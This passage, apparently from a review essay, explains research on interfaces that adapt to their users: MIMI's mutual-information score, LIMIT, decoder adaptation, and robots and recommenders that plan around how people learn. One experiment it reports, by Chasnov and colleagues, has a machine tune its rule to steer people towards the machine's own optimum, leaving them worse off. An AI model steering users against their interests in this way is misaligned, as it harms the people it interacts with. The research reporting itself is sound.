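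In tasks with many states, the observer averages separately in each state and recovers how the actions there compare. The observer still has to assume the overall level of value in each state. Potential shaping changes those levels, so averaging doesn't remove the ambiguity in them, although Giles and Chan's learner did remove it.

Two further guarantees for this kind of learner are only conjectures, one for a single repeated choice and the other for tasks with many states. In both, an observer can predict the choice probabilities the person will settle into, with a total error that grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices. If the conjectures are true, the observer can also find the best action with little total loss.

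Most of the evidence on changing learners comes from simulations that used programs in place of people. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* also used real data on liver transplants, but nobody can directly check the beliefs it inferred for the decision-makers. The 2026 results are purely mathematical. The 12 Lunar Lander players were real, but the method treated their beliefs as fixed. A person with a new interface may also stop learning long before they have made thousands of comparable choices. If the designer changes the interface in the meantime, the user has to start learning again, and an average over the whole recording mixes the two periods.

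## Can noise in a user's commands show how good an interface is?

A designer can sometimes improve an interface without knowing what its users want, because it may be enough to know which of two versions they can operate better. In *First Contact*, Reddy and colleagues propose a method called MIMI ("mutual information-maximizing interface") that compares versions without inferring any goal.

The method is meant for controls that have no obvious layout, such as forearm muscle signals used to operate a prosthesis. A program called a *decoder* turns those signals into movements. According to *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, most methods that adjust a brain-machine decoder during use require information about the user's intended movement. In *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric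 control*, this information comes from a game in which players steer a crosshair onto a planet, so they can be assumed to want to move towards it. Outside a game, the intention is often unknown.

### Less noise on a better interface

In the standard model, β describes the person, whereas MIMI treats noise partly as a property of the interface. Reddy and colleagues assume that users adapt partly to any interface but give noisier commands when it is unintuitive. With such an interface, people may be confused, press something at random because they are short of time, or try one command after another to see what works.

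The swapped keys from earlier show where this assumption can fail. With β at 2 and a known target, a user who has missed the swap and one who knows about it both produce presses with an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the confidently wrong user looks as consistent as the fully adapted one. A user who thinks there is a 50% chance that the keys are swapped presses at random, which gives 1 bit. Noise therefore rises as the user starts to doubt the old layout and falls only as they become confident in the new one.

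### From noise to a score

Let s be the current state, x the user's command and s′ the next state. MIMI's score adds two amounts of mutual information. The first is how much the state reveals about the command:

$$I(s;x) = H(x) - H(x \mid s)$$

Reddy and colleagues want to penalise noise, H(x | s), which measures how unpredictable the command is to someone who can see the state. Penalising it alone would reward an interface so frustrating that users give up and always send the same command. Including H(x), which measures how varied the commands are overall, prevents this.

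The second amount is how much influence the command has on what happens next:

$$I(x;s' \mid s) = H(x \mid s) - H(x \mid s,s')$$

An interface that ignores its user gets zero here. This term can't identify an intuitive interface by itself, though. If someone rearranges the keys of a keyboard at random, each key still types exactly one letter, so users have as much influence as before. Reddy and colleagues add the first term to favour the familiar layout. The sum is

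$$I(s;x) + I(x;s' \mid s) = H(x) - H(x \mid s,s') = I\big(x;(s,s')\big).$$

The score is high if users send varied commands and an observer can work out each command from the change it caused.

### Scoring and improving an interface

Calculating the score exactly would require the user's policy and the dynamics, and MIMI has neither. It estimates the score by training a neural network T to tell real records from fake ones, in which a command drawn at random from the same recordings replaces the real command. The estimate is

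$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\big[T(x,s,s')\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,T(\bar x,s,s') - b(s,s')} + b(s,s') - 1\Big],$$

where x̄ is the random command and b is a second network that tightens the estimate. On average, this estimator, known as TUBA, cannot exceed the true mutual information. If commands have nothing to do with their effects, the best the networks can do is output zero everywhere, and the estimate is then 0.

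MIMI uses this estimate to search for a better interface:

1. Choose a mapping from commands to actions, at random in the first few rounds.
2. Let the user attempt their own tasks with it for ten episodes, and record every state, command and next state.
3. Train the two networks on part of the recording for 1,000 steps.
4. Calculate the score on the rest of the recording, which reduces the risk of rewarding chance patterns.
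5. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the scores of untried mappings from those of the mappings tried so far.
6. Use the predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next mapping, then return to step 2.

Steps 5 and 6 are a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or effort. Training the networks fully in step 3 would keep the user waiting between mappings. Reddy and colleagues stop training early because they need only the ranking of the interfaces, not the exact amount of information.

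### The noise penalty cancels out

H(x | s) appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels out. The final score therefore does not penalize commands that are unpredictable in a given state, although that penalty was the reason for adding the first term.

This matters most when each command has its own reliable effect. The command can then be inferred from its effect, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and the score equals H(x). For example, a user who knows the layout of a four-button remote control might want the four functions 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time, which gives a score of 1.75 bits. If someone scrambles the buttons and the user starts pressing them at random, the score rises to 2 bits, so MIMI would select the scrambled remote.

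Losing the penalty also has an advantage, because H(x | s) measures more than error. If G is the user's goal, then

$$H(x \mid s) = I(x;G \mid s) + H(x \mid s,G).$$

A skilled user moves the cursor from the centre of a screen in whatever direction the target lies. This variation in direction looks like noise to an observer who doesn't know the target, but it belongs to the first term on the right. A designer would want to reduce only the second term, which is the noise that remains once the goal is known. Measuring that noise separately would require knowing the goal, which MIMI is designed not to need. Even in a brain interface, the decoder has to infer the user's intention statistically from the recorded signals, as *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* describes.

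Reddy and colleagues nevertheless found that better interfaces tended to get higher scores. They did not test why, so any explanation is an inference from the formula and the set-up of each experiment.

### Five sets of old recordings

Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to recordings from five earlier studies, totaling 540,000 time steps. In one, people typed by looking at one of eight buttons. In two others, they used their gaze to make a simulated robot arm flip a switch or reach for a bottle. The last two used the game Lunar Lander, and one of them was the study of players' false beliefs about the game's physics. Each study had 12 participants and compared an ordinary interface with one that assisted the user.

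The score predicted how well people did in four of the five cases. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means that the score and the true reward put all cases in the same order. When Reddy and colleagues averaged over participants, the interface with the highest score also had the highest reward in all five cases. Choosing between two interfaces at random would give this result about 3% of the time.

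Each point in the correlations was one person using one interface. Part of the 0.43 correlation may therefore reflect differences between people, since a skilled player may win more often and give more informative commands on any interface. The averages over participants are better evidence about the interfaces.

In the other Lunar Lander study, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant there prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands, so a command revealed little about the next moment. But by keeping the lander in the air, the assistant gave the player more influence over where it ended up. Reddy and colleagues therefore replaced the next state with a later one:

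$$I\big(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+\Delta})\big)$$

The correlation became positive when the offset Δ was set to the maximum episode length, 1,000 steps. The bottle task used the same setting.

Besides allowing for delayed effects, the longer offset probably lets the final state partly stand in for the missing goal, because where an episode ends often indicates what the user wanted. Suppose two keys move a cursor one cell left or right, a trial consists of three presses, and the user is equally likely to want to finish on the left or the right. The table compares the score for single steps with the information that the final position gives about the first press.

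| User | Trials ending on the wanted side | Score for single steps | Score for first press and final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the correct key | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Presses at random | 50% | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Always presses the wrong key | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The single-step score is the same for all three users. The longer offset identifies the random user, because that user's later presses often undo the first. It still can't distinguish a user who always succeeds from one who always fails.

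Reddy and colleagues call the choice of Δ the main limit on how widely the method applies. They found a suitable value for Lunar Lander by checking the scores against the true rewards, which a designer who needs MIMI would not have. That designer would instead have to know roughly how long a user's commands take to have their intended effect.

The same problem would arise with newer assistants that take over part of the control. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* describes a system by Johannes Lee and colleagues in which an AI "copilot" interprets a user's intention and helps carry it out. It improved one paralysed participant's performance almost fourfold on tasks such as moving a cursor. If such a copilot often changes the user's commands, it could score low at a short offset because of the interventions that help the user.

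### Twelve people with a rotated mouse

A score that predicts which existing interface is better may not be able to guide the design of a new one. To test whether it can, Reddy and colleagues had 12 people steer a cursor from the centre of a screen to a random target. The interface rotated the direction of their mouse movements by some angle. In one phase, each person used five random angles for ten episodes each. In the other, MIMI searched for a better angle, trying up to 30 for ten episodes each. People improve with practice anyway, so the researchers varied which phase came first.

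With MIMI, users eventually moved almost straight to the target and did much better than with random angles. The rank correlation between the score and the true reward was 0.87. The search usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of about 180 degrees, which fully inverts the mouse. People can learn to use an inverted mouse by doing the opposite of what they would normally do. One participant described this strategy and found 90 degrees the hardest.

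The random interfaces were a fairly weak baseline, because most random rotations are awkward to use. An ordinary mouse would presumably have done at least as well as any interface MIMI found. Users also spent up to 300 episodes with the adaptive interface and only 50 with the random ones, so extra practice may explain some of the late improvement, regardless of which phase came first.

Participants agreed much more strongly that the system had improved over time when they used MIMI, averaging 5.83 out of 7 compared with 3.33 without it. Their sense of control rose from 4.08 to 4.92, but this change was not statistically significant. The change in whether the system responded as they expected was not significant either.

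The high correlation is puzzling because this study used one-step effects. At any angle, a rotation gives each mouse position a different effect on the cursor. Away from the edges of the screen, the exact score should therefore depend only on how varied the mouse positions are, and a confused user's positions may be more varied than a skilled user's.

One partial explanation is that users with a bad rotation sometimes got stuck at the edges, where different pushes can have the same effect, which lowers the score. The rest may come from the estimator. A briefly trained network may learn the cursor's position more easily than how far it moves in a single step. It would then mostly measure I(s;x), the term that does penalise noise. A user who heads straight for a target on the right keeps the cursor to the right of centre and keeps giving the same command, so position predicts the command better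 than it does for a user who wanders.

If this explanation is correct, MIMI works partly because its estimate is inaccurate, and training the networks longer could make the ranking worse. Researchers could check this on the existing recordings by training the estimator fully and recalculating the correlation.

### Hand gestures without an obvious layout

The final experiment had only one participant, Siddharth Reddy, the paper's first author. He played Lunar Lander with hand gestures, which a webcam recorded as the distances from his thumb to his four other fingertips. An interface with eight adjustable parameters converted these distances into commands for the main engine and the side thrusters. At first, some settings of these parameters required uncomfortable hand positions, and others never fired the side thrusters.

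After 200 episodes, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed successfully. Touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and slightly curling all the fingers fired the main engine. No gesture fired the left thruster alone, but he didn't need one, because he could descend by alternating between the right thruster and a gesture that fired the left thruster and main engine together.

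The cancellation is less of a problem here because many hand positions can produce the same thrust, so an observer can't always recover the gesture from its effect. H(x | s, s′) is then above zero, and the score favours mappings in which different gestures have different effects. This rewards control more than intuitiveness, but a user whose side thrusters don't work needs control first. The result comes from a single user who knew the method well, so it is weak evidence of how quickly others would learn such an interface.

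The largest interface in any of the experiments had eight parameters. One that took a camera image or a recording from dozens of electrodes as input would need far more. Each new mapping needs fresh data from a person, and Bayesian optimisation becomes inefficient with many parameters.

### Signals from machine to person

The cancellation happens because only the user knows the goal. When a machine sends information to a person, the machine has the message and can check how the person responds. *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) uses mutual information in this direction. In its main example, a device that has the location of a lost phone uses two strips of lights to guide someone to it. The device isn't told what the person is trying to do or how they interpret the lights.

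If z is the hidden information and a is the person's action, LIMIT tries to maximise

$$I(a;z \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s,z).$$

People should act differently for different messages but consistently for the same message. H(a | s, z) measures the noise in their response once the message is known, and nothing in the formula cancels it.

Because the exact quantity is hard to calculate, LIMIT trains three networks on a substitute. One chooses the signals, another predicts how the person will respond, and the third estimates z from a predicted sequence of states and actions. Training reduces the gap between predicted and real actions and the gap between estimated and true z. It gives recent data more weight because the person's interpretation changes as they learn.

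An informative signal can still mislead. Suppose the device shows a blue light when the phone is on the right and a red one when it's on the left, but the person reads the colours the other way round. Their movements are perfectly correlated with the phone's location, so the mutual information is at its maximum, yet they always walk away from the phone. This is the machine-to-person version of the inverted mouse. Christie and Losey rely on the person to notice the mistake and switch, which works only if people find out how well they did.

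In an online test, 37 people guessed the phone's position from coloured bars. Their guesses were significantly closer with signals from LIMIT than with signals from a random mapping. LIMIT's signals came from training on simulated people and stayed fixed during the test, so the test didn't measure *co-adaptation*, in which user and machine adapt to each other.

Eleven other people received signals that adapted to them, through lights, sounds and air-filled bags that pressed on a robot arm. Christie and Losey compared LIMIT with a method adapted from MIMI. The adapted method kept the Bayesian optimisation but maximised the true task reward, so it had more information than LIMIT. With lights, people finished significantly closer to the target when using LIMIT. With sounds and pressure, accuracy was similar, but people using LIMIT reached their final position faster and more directly.

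The comparison didn't test MIMI's score, because the other method had replaced it. Each task also lasted only five or ten rounds, whereas in Reddy and colleagues' study, MIMI used ten episodes just to evaluate one mapping. The statistical tests treated each person's rounds as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

### What people expect from a signal

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a code makes sense to people. For example, a light on an autonomous car could be fully on for aggressive driving, half on for defensive driving and off for a style in between. Each style has its own signal, so an observer can learn the code, but most people would expect the in-between style to have the in-between brightness.

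In a follow-up first posted in 2024, Christie, Nemlekar and Losey, in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, add such expectations to LIMIT. One is *proportionality*, which means that similar messages should have similar signals. Another, which they call *convexity*, is that opposite messages should have opposite signals. If r(s, z) is the signal for message z, the convexity penalty is

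$$\sum \big\| r(s,z) + r(s,-z) \big\|^2,$$

which is zero when the signals for z and −z are exact opposites. The interface can still choose whether bright means aggressive or defensive for a particular person.

The two expectations conflicted during training, because convexity spreads signals out while proportionality groups them. In simulations, convexity worked better. Fifteen people then used the convexity version, the original LIMIT and the reward-based method to find a hidden treasure and to avoid a simulated car. They made significantly smaller errors with convexity in the treasure task, but the difference in collisions in the driving task was only borderline significant. Of the ratings, only perceived consistency in the treasure task differed significantly between methods.

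This approach includes intuitiveness directly in the objective, so it doesn't rely on reduced noise to identify the intuitive code. However, the designer must know what people expect, and one plausible expectation can conflict with another.

For some tasks, the designer can start from a familiar layout. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) built a brain interface around the QWERTY keyboard. Two people with paralysis typed by attempting finger movements, which the system could decode accurately after as few as 30 calibration sentences. *MyoGestic* also used attempted gestures, but decoded them from muscle signals. Four people with spinal cord injuries and three with amputations gained several controllable movements within ten minutes.

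### When the decoder adapts too quickly

MIMI gives people ten episodes with each mapping. In the mouse study, they improved during those episodes, so the score partly measures how quickly they can learn an interface. A mapping that is difficult at first but excellent after a week would probably score lower than one that is easy from the start.

Experiments with muscle interfaces show that frequent changes can also disrupt learning. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) had 14 people use their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. The decoder adapted either slowly or fast throughout each five-minute trial. People tracked the target less accurately with the fast decoder, and their way of controlling the cursor changed less. *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning*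 (2026) also finds that how fast users learn depends on the settings for decoder adaptation.

Brain interfaces show a similar pattern over longer periods. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts learning, while occasional adjustments let users develop much the same skill as a fixed decoder does.

Madduri also varied a penalty on how strongly the decoder amplified muscle signals. A higher penalty made users put in more effort but didn't significantly change how well they tracked. Two interfaces can therefore allow equally good control but differ in how tiring they are. MIMI's score doesn't include effort, so it could be the same for both.

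An interface may not need to keep adapting. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best fixed decoder if the user learns that decoder optimally. Adaptation is useful when nobody can find the best decoder in advance, or when the signals drift. The designer of the rotated-mouse study already knew a good fixed decoder, but nobody knew one for hand gestures.

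Another option is to adapt the user's training. In *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025), people see a three-dimensional map in which each hand gesture has its own region. A cursor marks the muscle pattern they are producing, so they can practise keeping their gestures distinct.

### Did the user change, or only the situation?

When the user and the interface both adapt, it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of brain interfaces for speech, warns that better performance may come from the user's control, from updates to the decoder or from stronger assumptions built into its language model. It also notes that the decoder that is most accurate on old recordings may not be the easiest for people to learn to use.

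Old recordings have a further weakness, because users would have behaved differently with another decoder. *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control Based on Linear Regression and Closed-Loop Training Protocol* compares training with and without live feedback. Researchers can retrain a controller later from recordings made without feedback, but with feedback the person and controller respond to each other, so the person must take part while the controller is trained.

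Madduri's later work on muscle interfaces appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the team sees the work as a way to predict and shape how users behave. Waggoner (2026) replies in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the data fit more than one account of how the users adapted. The team estimates a user's strategy by fitting a straight-line relationship between the situation on the screen and the person's muscle activity. Waggoner points out that changing the decoder also changes the situations the user encounters, and this can alter the fitted line even if the user's strategy stays the same.

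For example, suppose a user's effort equals the distance to the target, up to a maximum of 1. While a good decoder keeps the distance at 1 or less, the fitted line has a slope of 1. If a worse decoder keeps the cursor 2 units away, effort is still 1 and the slope falls to 0.5. The user seems to have become less responsive but is still following the same rule.

Waggoner's formal proof covers the opposite case by constructing a user whose strategy changes within a stretch of recording. The changes cancel in the fit, so the estimate is the same as for a user who never changed. This proves that the fit can miss adaptation, but not that it did in the experiment. Madduri also found changes in the muscle activity linked to each direction of movement. These changes support the claim that users adapted, but don't establish how.

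MIMI's score has the same ambiguity. A bad rotation brings the cursor to the edge of the screen more often, and the score can fall for that reason alone. Reddy and colleagues don't need to know the cause to choose the better interface, but they would need to know it to conclude that users found that interface more intuitive.

Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder that don't depend on what the user is doing. Because the researcher controls these changes, they can help separate the user's response from the effect of new situations. Another approach is to measure the user's skill directly. *Towards subject-centered co-adaptive brain-computer interfaces based on backward optimal transport* (Peterson, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) does this for an interface that people control by imagining movements. Its method adapts the data from each new session to an existing decoder,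 assesses how well the user is producing the required brain signals and reports the result to them.

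## What if the system plans for adaptation, or users adapt to steer it?

A machine can use a person's adaptation as well as measure it. The robots that helped simulated learners, for example, sometimes pulled an arm only to show the person the result. A machine can go further and choose each action partly for how the person will respond later. The person may likewise choose actions for their effect on the machine, which makes those actions poor evidence of what the person wants at that moment.

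### A robot that fails on purpose

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gradually learns what a robot can do. They clear a table together over several rounds, and both receive a payoff equal to the number of objects that end up in the bins. The robot knows all the payoffs. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the near bottle, or that it can't lift the far bottle while the bottle is full.

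| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot moves first in each round, and the person responds in the way they believe is best. At first they just clear the cups, whatever the robot does. After seeing how an action turns out, they learn that action's row of the table with probability α, and nothing about the other rows. Someone who learns from watching the bin fall will move it next time, but still has no reason to empty the bottle.

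With three rounds and an α of 0.9, the robot's best plan is to reach for both bottles every time. The first attempt scores 0, but the person will probably empty the bottle in the next round, and the expected total is 7.56. Earlier work assumed *complete adaptation*, in which one lesson can teach the person every row. A robot that assumes this starts with the near bottle, which scores 1 instead of 0 and seems to teach just as much, and then reaches for both. It expects a total of 8.56 but will get only 4.6 if people learn one row at a time.

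Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both plans with 60 people and a real robot. When the robot had to guess what people had learned, the partial-adaptation plan earned 42% more than the other. When the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot their answers, it earned 52% more. The calculation above predicts an advantage of 64%. The measured advantage was smaller partly because some people emptied the bottle before they had any reason to, explaining that there was enough time. People also learned more slowly than the model assumed. In the partial-adaptation group that wasn't asked these questions, 73% had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, compared with 90% in the model.

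Planning is easy when the robot can see what the person has learned. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that once the person knows a row, the best plan is to stay with the most rewarding row they know. Any other row worth teaching would have been better to teach earlier, when more rounds were left to benefit from it. When the robot can't see what the person knows, it has to track three possibilities for each of its actions, or 59,049 combinations for ten actions.

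In simulations of randomly generated tasks, the advantage of the partial-adaptation plan shrank with more rounds, because everyone eventually learns. The robot knew the payoffs in this game, and they were the same for the person, so it never had to infer a goal.

### When the machine has a different goal

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, study games in which the person and the machine want different things. A person moves a mouse or touches a screen to set a number h, and tries to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar is the person's cost, which also depends on a number m that the machine sets and the person can't see. The machine's own cost is

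$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2.$$

For any given h, the machine does best by setting m equal to h. Its lowest possible cost is 0, which it reaches when both numbers are 0.

The outcome depends on how the machine adapts. Suppose, for example, the person's cost is (h − 1)² + (m + ½)², so they want h to be 1 and m to be −½.

| Machine's behaviour | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
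| Adjusts m slowly | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| Keeps m equal to h at every moment | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| Keeps m at twice h | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The first row is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own number. When m moves slowly, the person treats it as fixed and chooses h = 1. The second row is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where one side leads and the other follows. The person notices that the bar responds as if m followed h, so they choose the best point where m equals h.

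Chasnov and colleagues found this shift in their first experiment. Twenty people played against a machine that reduced its cost step by step at seven different speeds. Their choices were close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and to the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest, and the shift lowered their costs.

In the second experiment, with 20 other people, the machine followed a straight-line rule that set m for each h. It varied the constant in the rule between paired trials, measured how people responded, and chose the rule that was best for it given that response. People then adjusted to the new rule, and the process repeated. Play moved towards an equilibrium in which each side correctly predicts how the other responds. The change was statistically significant in how people responded but not in the numbers they chose. It left the people better off and the machine worse off,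 so a machine doesn't necessarily gain by modelling its user.

The third experiment, again with 20 new people, gave the machine a simpler and more powerful method. It used the rule m = Lh in one trial and a slightly steeper or flatter rule in the next. It then compared its own costs in the two trials and changed L in the direction that reduced them. In the example, raising L from 1 to 2 moves the person's best choice of h from 0.25 to 0, which is the machine's ideal outcome. The machine doesn't need to estimate the person's cost, because its own cost already reflects how the person reacts. After repeated adjustments, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, and the people playing were worse off.

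Someone who saw only the person's choices at the end would see h settle near 0 and might think the person wanted this. In the example, the person would rather have h at 1. An observer who knows the machine's rule can avoid this mistake by including that rule in the dynamics, as with an interface.

These people had unusually clear goals, because the researchers set their costs and displayed them as a bar. In everyday use, people have to work out for themselves how well they are doing, and may respond less predictably.

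Other machines do estimate the person's cost function. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that does so while it assists wrist movements. Twenty people alternated between two-minute trials with the robot's help and one-minute trials without it. For one representative participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds. But a stable estimate describes how someone behaves with that robot, and may not hold with a different one.

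### Demonstrations meant to teach

People can also plan for how a machine will learn from them. In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The person therefore benefits from actions that reveal the reward function, even if those actions are otherwise worse for them. The Minecraft assistant described earlier comes from research on these games.

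*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to learn whether it may step on the grass. A *literal* person, who just wants to get somewhere, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement if both are allowed. A *pedagogic* person, who wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass if it is allowed, because walking on the pavement would leave the robot unsure.

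The robot can interpret a walk on the pavement in two ways. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden before the robot sees the walk. Afterward, a robot that assumes a literal person assigns a probability of one third to the grass being allowed. A robot that assumes a teacher is certain that the grass is forbidden. The table shows the average log-loss of the robot's belief about the grass.

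| Person | Robot assumes | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0 bits |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.29 bits |
| Literal | Literal | 0.69 bits |
| Literal | Teaching | Infinite |

The last loss is infinite because the robot sometimes rules out the truth. If a robot takes a teacher literally, the only problem is that it learns less than it could.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game with shared payoffs, though some rows may tie. The proof compares neighbouring rows. The robot that expects teaching does at least as well with a teacher as any other robot, because its behaviour is the best response to a teacher. Teaching does at least as well as acting literally when the robot expects a literal person, because teaching means choosing actions that help this robot. The robot that expects a literal person does at least as well with one as any other robot,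 because its behaviour is the best response to a literal person. Assuming a literal person is therefore safer when the assumption might be wrong.

To test whether this holds for real people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or subtract 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group, the teachers, knew that a learner would watch and that they would also earn a bonus for the learner's points. The teachers visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles more often than the first group.

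As the theory predicts, assuming a teacher when the person was literal gave significantly worse results than the opposite mistake. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed a literal person inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the robot that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant. In simulations, where people followed the teaching model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better.

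One reason is that people differ. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the robot that expected teaching would have been the more accurate one, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that nobody identified.

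Giving the robot a mixture of the two models didn't help, although the mixture predicted the teachers' actions much better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring goals. Their proof uses an example in which one goal occurs twice as often in the data as the other, but the observer assumes that both are equally common. A distorted model of behaviour can then partly cancel the observer's mistake. With the right prior, the better predictor in that example also infers goals better.

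### Liking songs to get better ones

Teachers try to help the machine, but users of recommendation systems may also mislead it to get the results they want. Suppose a user would enjoy a cat video, worth 1 to them, but expects that watching it will fill the next ten places in their feed with cat videos, also worth 1 each. If they skip it, they expect ten mixed videos worth 2 each. Watching is worth 11 in total and skipping is worth 20, so they skip. An observer who assumes that people judge each video by itself would infer that this user dislikes cat videos.

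Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people in two five-minute sessions. All the songs came up at random, so the recommendations could not influence how people behaved. Only the instructions differed, in two respects:

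- **The reward for planning ahead.** Half the people expected personal recommendations at the end. The others believed that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.
- **The description of the algorithm.** Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group got no such information.

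People liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs if they were told that likes mattered most, and 6.4 if they were told that listening time did. Compared with no description, the first description raised the number by about three and the second lowered it by about three. The description of listening time didn't mention likes, so people seem to have started out believing that likes matter and then stopped.

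People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They spent less time on each song, as if they were giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback.

If people press "like" to improve their own recommendations, a description of the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. However, Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this on any measure. They suggest that participants brought habits from services such as Spotify, where planning ahead is useful. Some participants may also have wanted to give the researchers useful data.

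Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't fully explain the results, since the people who expected recommendations also used controls that the instructions never mentioned. This makes it unlikely that these people were simply doing as they were told, but they may just have paid more attention to the task.

Comments from a survey after the experiment are more direct evidence. One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, used private browsing or kept several accounts. In about 47% of the answers, people clearly described changing their behaviour to influence later recommendations. In 28% they did not, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely.

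Such behaviour can mislead a company that compares two algorithms by counting likes. A new algorithm may get more likes because people enjoy its suggestions, or because they are working harder to correct it.

People who provide training data for AI systems may also answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, which found that people often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. Sometimes they overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. Developers who treat such answers as plain preferences will misread them in the same way as the skipped cat video.

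### Getting people to choose as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to change how people answer so that they fit the model, rather than improving the model as the approaches so far have done. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and an algorithm infers a reward function from the comparisons.

The algorithm has to assume what people compare when they choose between clips. It is usually assumed to be *partial return*, the total reward within each clip, but it could be regret, the reward lost by not making the best choices. For example, a van might start five moves from a goal worth 50, where each move costs 1 and each coin is worth 1. In one clip, the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal, for −3. Someone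 who judges by partial return prefers the first clip. But if the van then went straight to the goal, its total reward, including the clip, would be 41 after the first clip and 45 after the second, so someone who judges by regret prefers the second. An algorithm that wrongly assumes partial return may conclude from this second choice that the person dislikes coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people's answers. All participants first learned what each object in the game was worth. The researchers then displayed each clip's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage answers based on regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.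 The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the intended rule.

| Method | People per group | Partial return: without → with influence | Regret: without → with influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
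| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked for both rules, but it requires knowing the reward function the algorithm is supposed to find. Training worked for both rules in the same game, but only the training in partial return carried over to a new game. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and do the calculation, and people's answers were already fairly close to the regret rule without training.

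The effect of wording was smaller, and significant only for partial return. In a further experiment, which added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the regret question didn't significantly increase agreement with the regret rule. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people also count the luck of where the van ended up, but its only significant effect was to move them towards regret.

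The significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation. With about ten people per group, this probably makes the effects look more certain than they are.

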